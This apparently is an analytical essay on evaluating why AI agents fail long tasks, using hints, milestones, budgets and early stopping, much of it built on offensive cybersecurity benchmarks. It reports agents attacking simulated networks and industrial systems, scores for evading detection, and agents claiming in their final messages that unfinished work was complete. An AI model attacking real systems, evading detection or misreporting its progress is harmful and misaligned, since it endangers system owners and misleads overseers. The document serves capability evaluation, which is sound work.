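Results on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, put an upper limit on how much a hint could help more recent models. The benchmark has one version that describes the flaw to the agent and another that gives only a general description of the task. OpenAI used only the second, without showing the agent the applications' source code, and reported success rates of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A description of the flaw could therefore raise GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Knowledge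 may still matter on these tasks, since the model may already have it or be able to discover it by probing the application.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests that start the agent with different amounts of information. In ExploitGym, the agent receives a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must develop a working attack. In SEC-bench Pro, it receives the relevant files and the broad category of flaw, and must find the flaw itself. Comparing a model's scores on the two tests doesn't measure how much it helps to know where the flaw is, because the tests use different collections of flaws and define success differently. Running the same flaws with each amount of starting information would measure it.

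OpenAI's most open-ended security test required GPT-5.6 Sol to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The main problem was deciding which leads were worth pursuing and how to develop them, which OpenAI calls "exploit development judgement". OpenAI says the breadth of the model's search was not the main bottleneck. This judgement draws on both experience in the field and general planning skill, and is hard to write down as a hint. An expert can supply some of it by picking the best of several actions the agent proposes, a method known as expert best-of-N.

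### What each kind of hint can isolate

The headline experiment, with its missing raking function, shows how much the wording of a hint affects what we can learn from it.

| Hint | Example | What success suggests | What else may have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | A textbook paragraph on raking | The agent didn't know the method or hadn't recalled it | It learned that the weighting deserves attention |
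| Plan | A list of the three scripts that matter, in order | It could carry out the steps but had trouble choosing or ordering them | It no longer had to search the archive |
| Location of the error | A note that the weights are wrong | It knew the method but hadn't checked its work | It no longer had to check the other steps |
| Encouragement | A message that the task is solvable | It had stopped too early | It learned that "No Data" is the wrong answer |
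| Worked code | The missing function | It couldn't write this part reliably | It had fewer steps left and received the method with the code |

OpenAI's rough plan fits more than one row because it gave the order of the steps and also identified the relevant parts of the network, which a specialist might have recognised without help. The solver code combined even more kinds of help, so its success is especially hard to interpret.

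The clearest case of encouragement alone comes from tests of GPT-5.3-Codex by Irregular, another security company. When the model gave up or asked for hints, which it had been instructed not to do, Irregular made it continue without giving it any new information. The effect is unknown because the system card doesn't report how often the model would have succeeded without this intervention. Comparing success rates with and without it would be an easy way to measure persistence.

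### Controls for leaks, shorter tasks and renewed effort

A hint may contain the answer, or enough of it for the agent to work out the rest. One safeguard is to base the hints on other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) had GPT-4o study an agent's failures on training tasks and turn them into short rules, such as making sure a container is open before trying to put something in it. The rules used placeholders instead of specific object names, so they couldn't give away the solution to a new task. The agent received three rules at the start and had the same step limit as an agent without hints.

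Ibrahim and colleagues then trained models on the successful attempts with the hints removed. These models completed up to 91% of simulated household tasks without hints, compared with 79% for the baseline agents. The benefit therefore didn't depend on seeing the hints during the task, although some of it may have come from the extra training. Such rules also partly describe procedure, so the result doesn't show that the agents had lacked facts about kitchens.

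A hint can also help by shortening the task. To control for this, an experiment can remove a similar amount of routine work and leave the specialist part in place. On the headline task, one group of agents could receive the weighting function and another could receive working code for merging the data and repairing the file paths. If both groups improve equally, task length is the more likely problem. If only the first group improves, the difficulty is specific to the weighting. Matching the amount of work takes care, since ten lines of specialist code may replace more effort than a hundred lines of routine code.

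When a hint arrives midway through an attempt, renewed effort is the hardest effect to rule out. An agent that was about to quit may carry on simply because it received a message. To measure this effect, an evaluator can send other agents an irrelevant hint of the same length at the same point. Suppose that agents succeed 20% of the time without a hint, 30% with a page about an unrelated statistical method, and 70% with a page about raking. Then 10 percentage points come from receiving any page, and 40 come from the content of the page on raking. The group without a hint is still necessary because irrelevant advice can do harm. If the unrelated page had lowered success to 5%, comparing only the two pages would exaggerate the value of the information.

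Experiments like this need more trials than OpenAI ran on its range. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 20% to 40%, an evaluator needs about 80 attempts in each group. Those attempts should cover many tasks, since thirty attempts at one network mostly measure how the agent does on that network.

Hints can also be given in order, from weakest to strongest. On the headline task, the first hint would be only that the weights are wrong. The second would add that the method named in the README requires repeated adjustments, the third would be the textbook page, and the fourth would be the code. An agent that succeeds after the first hint already knew about raking and had failed to check its work. If it succeeds only with the textbook page, it probably lacked the method. An agent that has the page and still needs the code knows what to do but can't do it reliably,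 which could be because it lacks specialist programming skill or because it is generally careless.

Each level should start from a fresh attempt. If one agent receives all four hints in turn, it has spent more time on the task by the fourth, and that extra time may explain the improvement. The order can also mislead if a later hint leaves out something from an earlier one. OpenAI's three conditions went roughly from weak to strong, but the jump from a rough plan to partial code was large. An intermediate hint that described the difficult step without the code might have shown whether o3 and o4-mini were missing the method or only the ability to carry it out.

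## Testing subgoals separately and starting from completed ones

Another way to locate a failure is to do part of the task for the agent and test it on the rest. Suppose an agent rarely gets the right coefficient in the headline experiment, but usually gets it when given a correctly weighted dataset. Most of its failures must then begin before the regression. Tests like this rely on subgoals, also called milestones, which are intermediate results that an evaluator can check.

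### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposes two methods for estimating how often an agent would complete a task that it almost always fails. Measuring this rate by repeating the task takes many attempts. An agent with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average to succeed once, and it has a 37% chance of failing all of the first 100.

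The milestone method spreads the attempts over the parts of the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works:

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. The agent tries many times to reach the first milestone from the beginning of the task.
3. For each later milestone, the agent starts in a state where the earlier ones are already complete, and again tries many times.
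4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates.

In symbols, with *M*₁ to *M*ₙ as the milestones and the vertical bar meaning "given",

*P*(task) = *P*(*M*₁) × *P*(*M*₂ | *M*₁) × … × *P*(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁).

The headline experiment could have three milestones: scripts that run, a correctly weighted dataset, and the right number in the answer file. Suppose the agent gets the scripts running in 60 of 100 attempts. Starting from working scripts, it produces the right dataset in 10 of 100. Starting from the right dataset, it reports the correct number, −0.118, in 90 of 100. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4%, and weighting is the weakest stage.

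Dividing the task also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones of equal length, each with a true success rate of 10%, so the agent completes the whole task 1% of the time. In 100 full attempts, only about ten reach the second half and provide information about it. With roughly the same resources, an evaluator could run 100 attempts at each half, and the variance of the estimate would be about a fifth as large. Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task this way never increases the variance, provided the milestones are necessary.

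### What the stages can show about the cause

The careless agent and the agent with one weak specialist step, from the earlier example, had the same pass rate on twenty-step tasks. Their success rates at each stage would differ:

| Stage | Careless agent | Agent that fails at the specialist step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 84% | 100% |
| Steps 6–10 | 84% | 100% |
| Steps 11–15, including the specialist step | 84% | 50% |
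| Steps 16–20 | 84% | 100% |
| Whole task | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator could easily tell these agents apart with 100 attempts per stage. But real stages are less uniform, so a low success rate at the specialist stage could mean that the agent lacks the method or that the stage contains more work than the others.

A hint given at the start of that stage can help separate these explanations. On the headline task, every agent could start with working scripts and merged data, and half of them could also receive the textbook page on raking. No agent could then quit over a failed package installation before reaching the point where knowledge of raking matters. The experiment would also cost less than starting every agent from the beginning.

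Planning is harder to test this way, because whoever chose the milestones has already divided up the task and put the parts in order. A partial solution is to multiply the success rates of the stages and compare the result with the success rate on the whole task. Suppose an agent passes three stages 90%, 80% and 90% of the time when it starts each one from a tidy state prepared by a person. The product is about 65%, so if the agent completes only 40% of full attempts, doing the stages in one run lowers its success rate. It may forget earlier results, run short of tokens, or pass a later stage less often when it has to build on its own untidy work.

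The starting state affects what a subgoal test measures. Phuong and colleagues used "golden" solutions written by people for the completed stages. Højmark and colleagues started each attempt from the transcript of a randomly chosen attempt that had reached the previous milestone, and gave the agent only as many further messages as that attempt had left. This keeps the transcript's clutter and the used-up budget, so it gives a better estimate of success on the whole task. Starting from a golden solution is a better test of whether the agent can do the next stage at all. Running both tests would show how much the clutter reduces the agent's success rate.

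### When the agent never reaches a milestone

If an agent fails all 100 attempts at one milestone, the product is zero, although the true success rate at that milestone could be as high as 3%. Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N, is meant for these cases. At each step, the model writes *N* possible messages instead of one. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigned to each, and a human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent then continues from that message.

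The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Picking message number *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. The first message counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. The formula comes from assuming in advance that message *i* is the right choice with probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an endless list, these probabilities add up to 1.

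Suppose the agent needs three actions to produce the weighted dataset, and the expert picks message 1 from the first list, message 3 from the second and message 2 from the third. These choices add up to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits. The agent's estimated chance of reaching the milestone unaided is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%. Multiplying this by the 60% and 90% from the other two stages gives an estimate of about 0.4% for the whole task.

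A message's position on the list also helps diagnose the failure, because the model writes every message and the expert only chooses among them. If a correct raking procedure is repeatedly third, the model can produce the method but tends to put something else first. If none of sixteen messages repeats the adjustments, the model probably lacks the knowledge that it should. But the expert needs to know survey statistics to recognise the right message, so the choice itself supplies domain knowledge, and success with this help doesn't show that the agent lacked only general judgement.

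### How accurate the estimates are

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks, such as following a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. The agents used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for the other four. They succeeded often enough for the team to measure success rates directly, with 100 full attempts per task, and compare these with estimates from 100 attempts per milestone.

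They graded the full attempts in two ways. Under the strict rule, an attempt passed only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order. Nine of the ten success rates then fell within the confidence interval of the milestone estimate. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted, as it usually would in practice. Seven of the ten success rates now fell outside the interval, and all seven were above it. Some of the results were:

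| Task | Strict success rate | Success rate on final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of puzzles | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Two of the seven misses, on the Collatz task and one other, are within the sampling error of 100 attempts, since the success rate was less than two percentage points above the interval. The misses on the first three tasks in the table are too large to be sampling error.

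The milestone method underestimates success because it treats every attempt that misses the milestone as a failure, even if the agent reaches the right answer another way. On the headline task, an agent might ignore the psychologist's R scripts and rewrite the analysis in Python. Suppose 40% of attempts get the scripts running, and three quarters of those reach the right answer. The other 60% rewrite the analysis, and half of those succeed. The true success rate is 30% + 30% = 60%, but the milestone estimate is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

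Højmark and colleagues graded the same 100 attempts under both rules, so the table shows how common such cases were. On the trail of puzzles, 33 of the 79 attempts with the right final answer broke the strict rule. Some of these agents may have found a different route, and others may just not have submitted an intermediate answer. The team deliberately chose tasks with a natural order and expects larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could fix the faults in almost any order.

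Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real success rates. The repeated doubling task shows why. The agent has to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on through eight milestones, and it almost always succeeds. But even the first message on a list counts as 1 bit, so eight perfect first choices give an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, the figure in the table. A step at which nearly every message would help should have a weight close to 1 instead of 1/2.

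A correction formula can't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step adds a bit without making the task noticeably harder, until the easy task has as many bits as a hard one. You therefore can't tell the success rate from the number of bits. The experiment had only three expert-guided attempts per task. But the estimates came out too low even though the team left failed attempts out of the average, which should have raised them.

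Underestimates are worse than overestimates for someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability. A very low product of milestone rates may only mean that the evaluator didn't think of the route the agent would have taken. The rate at each stage still helps show where agents have trouble on the route the evaluator tested.

### Guided subtasks in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used subgoals differently. The benchmark has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a secret string by exploiting a weakness in a system. The original version divided each of 17 challenges into a series of questions, such as which file contains the flaw, ending with a request for the secret string. The agent had to answer the questions in order, and it moved on even when an answer was wrong.

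Across seven models, the agents solved these 17 challenges in 11.8% of attempts without the questions and 16.0% with them. They answered at least one question correctly in 53.8% of the guided attempts, so partial credit revealed differences between models even though almost all of them failed the full challenges.

The questions didn't help every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores were 17.5% without the questions and 23.5% with them, but the first score covers all 40 challenges and the second covers only 17 of them. It solved four of those 17 either way, gaining one and losing another when given the questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved two without the questions and none with them.

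Answering a question can also be easier than completing the same step unaided, because the question indicates what to look for. On one challenge, no model found the flaw in a login system without guidance. One of the guiding questions named the file containing the flaw, which was the answer to the previous question. With this help, two Claude models identified the flaw but still couldn't exploit it, while GPT-4o did both. Guided agents also had a different turn limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

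These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues later extended the questions to all 40 challenges, which changed the guided scores. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the 35 challenges the company runs, so researchers can no longer use the benchmark to find where strong models fail.

### Isolated tasks and full scenarios

An evaluator can compare a model's results on separate short tasks with its results on long ones that need similar skills, instead of dividing up one long task. The most isolated short task is a factual question. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines knowledge questions with practical exercises in attack and defence, and finds that a model that knows about security can't necessarily carry out either. A model may still fail an exercise because it lacks a fact that the questions didn't cover.

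The security company Irregular tests agents on both isolated practical tasks and multi-step scenarios. The isolated tasks each have a single objective and cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and avoiding detection. According to *CyScenarioBench*, the scenarios require an agent to choose between branches, keep track of what it has learned, and recover from its own errors. Irregular builds the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private so that models can't have memorised the solutions.

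| Model | Network attacks | Software flaws | Avoiding detection | Scenarios solved at least once | Average scenario success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the first model's result a "composition gap". It attributes the failures to the model sequencing and adapting techniques unreliably, not to a lack of techniques. Irregular may well have seen this in the transcripts, but the scores alone don't establish it. As in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's range, ordinary errors on individual steps could produce the gap even if the model planned perfectly.

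The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also found that the model did worse when a task required quick decisions or consistent reasoning over a long period. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the older model slightly different scores of 94%, 85% and 51% on the isolated tasks and 27% on the scenarios. These scores are fairer to compare with GPT-6 Astra's.

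In that comparison, average scenario success more than doubled, from 27% to 59%, while the score for avoiding detection barely changed, so better evasion is unlikely to explain the improvement. Either better planning or better technical skill might explain it. The success rate on software flaws rose from 85% to 100%. If each scenario contained five such steps, the chance of completing all five would rise from about 44% (0.85⁵) to 100%, which alone would slightly more than double the scenario success rate.

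GPT-6 Astra passed every attempt at the isolated tasks in two of the three areas but failed 41% of its scenario attempts. Either the scenarios contain harder steps than the isolated tasks, or the model has trouble combining steps. To find out which, Irregular would need to test each scenario's steps separately, starting each one with the previous step already completed. Irregular already distinguishes between single tasks, sequences along one branch of an attack, and full campaigns, so scores for the same attack at all three levels would be especially informative.

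In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap. GPT-5.5 solved AISI's six longest isolated tasks on every attempt, although one required a larger token budget. AISI estimates that each task would take a human expert at least eight hours. But GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Since the model can complete some long tasks reliably, the attack's length probably does not fully explain these failures. However, the attack is even longer than the isolated tasks and requires a wider range of skills.

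### Skills that fail in a crowded context

An agent can fail at a step that it performs correctly in isolation. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed attempts at tasks such as changing flight bookings, processing returns and retrieving medical records. It divided each task into subtasks and recorded the first one the agent got wrong. In many cases, the agent had gathered the right information but misused it. One agent collected all the times it needed from a customer-service database but miscalculated their average.

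Song and colleagues then gave the model only the list of times and asked for the average, and it consistently answered correctly. They found the same pattern with an airline's rules about which bookings passengers could change. The models applied the rules correctly in isolation but broke them more often when other information surrounded them. Breaking such rules accounted for half of o3's failures on the airline tasks.

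In these failures, the agent had the airline's rules in its instructions and could apply them, but an evaluator reading one of the transcripts might well conclude that it didn't know them. Song and colleagues blame distraction, because by the time the agent failed, the model's input also contained other instructions, messages from the user and the results of earlier searches. If they are right, removing this other material would help more than supplying the rules again.

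When the evaluator isolates a step by supplying a list of times and asking for the average, the agent has less irrelevant context to deal with, but it also no longer has to work out which numbers matter or what to do with them. Two further tests would separate these effects. One would keep the crowded context but ask for the average of a named list. The other would surround the short request with irrelevant text. Song and colleagues don't report success rates for their isolated checks, and they tested models from 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

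Their attempts to fix the problem provide some further support. In the online shop, they changed a tool so that it returned products already sorted by price. After this and other changes to the shop's tools, GPT-4.1's first mistake was misusing a tool's output in only one of 30 tasks, down from five.

### Failures hidden behind earlier failures

Recording only the first failure in each attempt can hide later ones, because an agent that stops at one obstacle never reaches the next. In Song and colleagues' medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 11 of 30, and in ten of those its first error was not retrieving all the patient's records. The team changed the tools to report how many records existed and how many the agent had seen, which eliminated all ten retrieval failures. But the agent now read so much data that it ran out of tokens on four tasks, and it broke a rule on another. The number of failed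 tasks fell from 11 to 5, whereas subtracting the ten retrieval failures would have predicted 1.

The same problem can affect conclusions about dangerous capabilities. AISI's cyber range "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The agent must get through ordinary office computers and networks before it can reach the equipment that controls physical machinery. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, among the tested models released up to February 2026, the most recent completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

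An average number of steps doesn't show which steps the models failed, so it isn't enough to conclude that they knew too little about industrial equipment. Steps also differ in difficulty. On AISI's other range, the simulated corporate network, the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that an expert would need about six hours for those steps and fourteen for the whole attack, so the attempt covered only 43% of the work measured by time.

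In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Under the milestone method, its success rate on the industrial part therefore counts as unmeasured.

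The following month, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, getting through both the IT sections and the industrial part each time. This result doesn't show whether the April version already had the industrial skill or the model acquired it between the two versions. A few attempts in April that started with the IT sections already complete would have tested that skill directly.

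## Holding knowledge fixed while lengthening the task or the budget

If an agent fails for lack of endurance, it should do worse as a task gets longer, even when the extra work requires no new knowledge. In the headline experiment, an evaluator could give the agent the textbook page on raking and ask for one coefficient from one archive, then five from five similar archives, then twenty. If the agent gets 90% of the coefficients right in the short version and 50% in the long one, missing knowledge can't explain the difference. A companion experiment keeps the task the same and increases the budget to see whether an agent that failed would then succeed.

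### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues lengthened a task that involves almost nothing except execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a list of common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and reports the new total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the words supply the plan. Suppose the dictionary includes river (−17), chair (42) and bread (−63), and the words arrive in that order:

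| Turn | Word | Addition | Correct total | Totals with one slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 0 − 17 | −17 | −17 |
| 2 | chair | −17 + 42 | 25 | 24 |
| 3 | bread | 25 − 63 | −38 | −39 |

The model in the last column makes one mistake, on turn 2. It fails on task accuracy from then on, because that measure requires a run with no mistakes. But turn 3 counts as correct under a separate measure, turn accuracy, because 24 − 63 is −39. Turn accuracy shows whether a model is getting worse at the work or only carrying an old error forward.

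Sinha and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the horizon formula, its average accuracy per turn must have been about 95.5% or less. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones although the task required no extra knowledge, so evaluators can't assume that a bigger model does better on long tasks because it knows more.

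Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause might have been the growing input or the model's own earlier mistakes. To find out, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at that point, so length alone did them little harm. The models' accuracy dropped when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

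Reasoning models did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct results, or because the history no longer contained their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped models without reasoning. This works for a running sum because the model needs to remember only the latest total, but most long tasks require remembering more.

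In a final experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models couldn't get beyond six. By the same horizon formula, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 2,000, so a short test would have shown no difference between them.

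### How far the sum represents real work

These results show that length can make a model fail even when it has both the knowledge and the plan, but not how many real failures have that cause. An agent with access to a computer would write a three-line program to add the numbers, just as the agent on the headline task uses R for the arithmetic. Real tasks also offer a choice of actions, often allow several correct plans, and let the agent correct mistakes, whereas task accuracy counts a run as failed after any mistake, even if the agent later corrects it. Sinha and colleagues accept most of this, and describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

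They looked for self-conditioning in failed attempts from more realistic benchmarks, using another team's annotations. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it, because the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier error. These percentages are only suggestive, because an agent that lacks a fact may also keep repeating an error.

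### Longer business tasks with the procedures supplied

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks that look more like office work. Agents run simulated businesses, such as a logistics firm or a factory, and receive documents that explain each procedure and scripts for some of the calculations. Longer tasks repeat and connect these procedures. Task length is the number of tokens that passed between a reference program and the tools as the program completed the task, from up to 64,000 in the shortest group to about a million in the longest. The limit on tool calls grew with the task and always exceeded the number of calls the reference program made.

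The averages over five models were:

| Length of task | Individual goals completed | Whole tasks completed | Failed final answers with under a quarter of the goals done and over half the allowance unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 90% | 76% | 2% |
| 256,000 tokens | 71% | 44% | 15% |
| 1 million tokens | 47% | 22% | 54% |

Random slips would produce the fall in whole tasks completed, but they don't explain why the share of individual goals completed roughly halved. An agent that missed each goal independently and at a fixed rate would complete the same share however long the task was. One reason for the drop is that later goals use the results of earlier ones, so a single bad result can spoil several goals. The last column suggests that stopping early also contributed. On the longest tasks, more than half of the failed final answers came from agents that had done little of the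 work and had plenty of allowance left.

A larger call budget also helped less on long tasks. Liu and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had met a failure early on. By the time these agents had made as many calls as the reference program, they had completed 61% of goals on the shortest tasks and 51% on the longest. With their full call allowance, they completed 89% and 57%. When a check rejected an agent's work on a goal, up to seven retries fixed 88% of the problems on the shortest tasks but only 73% on the longest.

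The longer tasks also had more connections between activities and more shared resources to schedule, so they demanded better coordination as well as more endurance. In the simulated marketing business, agents sometimes submitted figures that the supplied script had computed correctly but that broke a rule about sources or audience size. The rate of these rejections rose from 3% to 17% as tasks got longer. Failing to fit a correct result to the rest of the work looks more like weak planning than weak persistence, though a person who knew marketing well might have foreseen the conflict.

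### Larger budgets in security tests

The best-known experiments on budgets come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, which ran some of their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both groups tested models from November 2025 and older models. To let agents work for that long, AISI used a compaction tool, which condenses the earlier history to fit the model's input limit, and Irregular did something similar.

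Older models gained less from the extra budget. According to AISI, many of them plateaued quickly because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have understated the models' ability.

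Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. To reach 60% at the same rate, the model would need another 5.6 doublings, for a total of about 2.4 billion tokens.

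An attempt under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a determined user could afford to keep an agent working for a long time. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that have already made a mistake they can't recover from.

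Agents often fail to notice such wrong turns. *BAGEN* (2026) had models attempt Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and asked them partway through whether they could still finish within budget. In attempts that eventually failed, the models answered yes more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

### What the extra tokens buy

A larger budget allows more guesses, so the late successes don't prove that the agents had the knowledge all along and only needed persistence. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance of success for every 2 million tokens. If it started again each time, it would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once within 50 million tokens, without ever building on its earlier work. In a hacking task, obtaining the secret string would also confirm that it had succeeded.

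AISI's article doesn't compare one long attempt with many short ones that use the same total number of tokens. That comparison would show how much of the gain came from sustained work. If 25 attempts of 2 million tokens solved as many tasks as one attempt of 50 million, the gain would come mostly from repeated guessing.

A larger budget can also let an agent acquire knowledge it lacked. The agent that had never heard of raking might adjust the survey weights for age, then sex, then region, compare the result with the census, and see that age no longer matched. Given enough tokens, it might adjust for age again, see that sex was now slightly off, and keep going until the weights settled, in effect reinventing raking. An evaluator who saw the larger budget fix the failure could easily conclude, wrongly, that missing knowledge hadn't caused it. Hacking tasks give an agent many chances to learn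 this way, since each probe of a target can reveal something about it. A larger budget hardly helped on the short factual questions that Jin and colleagues used, where there was nothing to probe.

To separate these effects, an evaluator could give half the agents a sheet of relevant facts about the target and its software, and test both halves at each budget. If the larger budget helps agents with the sheet as much as those without it, the agents weren't mainly using the extra tokens to discover those facts. Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't separate the effects, because the newer models probably also know more. AISI also cautions that it couldn't measure how much of the gain came from the scaffold, and that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

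AISI also warns that its results may not hold outside hacking, and other benchmarks support this warning. On the long web-browsing tasks of *Odysseys* (2026), doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%. At least 14% would have failed with any number of steps, some of them because the agent collected information but never wrote the report. In *SynthDCB* (2026), which tests agents that control devices, raising the limit from 20 turns to 50 helped much less. The GPT models gained 0.13 percentage points each, while DeepSeek gained 3.1 points and Gemini gained 14.7. So the same budget may cut one model off during useful work and be more than another can use, even on the same tasks.

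### Agents that stop early

A larger budget does not help an agent that stops before using up its current one. Zheng and colleagues examined 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, and half of these stops came before it had used a third of the time. In 87% of the cases, the agent claimed in its last message that the work was complete. Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not the submission had improved their score.

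To find out how much agents lose by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task. When one run stopped, they looked for others that had a similar score at that moment and were still going. By the deadline, those others had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab, and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Because the model is the same, this comparison holds its knowledge fixed about as well as any could. However, the agents chose whether to continue, and those that did may have had a more promising idea. The gain persisted when Zheng and colleagues also matched AutoLab runs on their recent progress, which makes that explanation less likely.

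They also used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of having the scaffold start a fresh run whenever an agent quit. This would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limit. That gain measures the value of a second attempt, not of pressing the agent to continue its first. Moving time from a run that was still working to a fresh one would have lost more than 5 points on both benchmarks. So while an agent is still working, continuing is usually better than starting over, because it keeps the progress already made.

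Few experiments measure the effect of telling an agent to continue. EdgeBench, another benchmark that Zheng and colleagues used, doesn't let agents stop when they choose to, but its published results are only averages across tasks and models. A direct test would be to randomly choose half of the agents that try to stop and tell them to keep working.

Early stopping can also make a capable model look bad at research engineering to someone who reads only the scores at the deadline. The two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab came last when Zheng and colleagues divided their gains by the time allowed, but first and second when they divided by the time each model worked.

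Some agents stop early because they check their work poorly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on long command-line tasks, and on average they passed 6.4%. Many runs hit the time limit after making partial progress. When an agent stopped on its own, it had often failed to notice that the work was unfinished. Prompting such an agent to continue might help, but so might prompting it to check its answer. If an experiment used only the first prompt, researchers would attribute the whole improvement to persistence.

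Persistence can also do harm when an agent doesn't recognise that it has finished. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on shorter and longer examples of work. The agent trained on the longest examples was best at recovering from trouble but did worse on some easy tasks. It would write a working program, notice a small formatting problem, and break the program while trying to fix it. On one task it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, compared with 5 of 8 for an agent trained on shorter examples. That difference is too small to rely on, but the failed runs show how it could arise.

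### Losing track of earlier work

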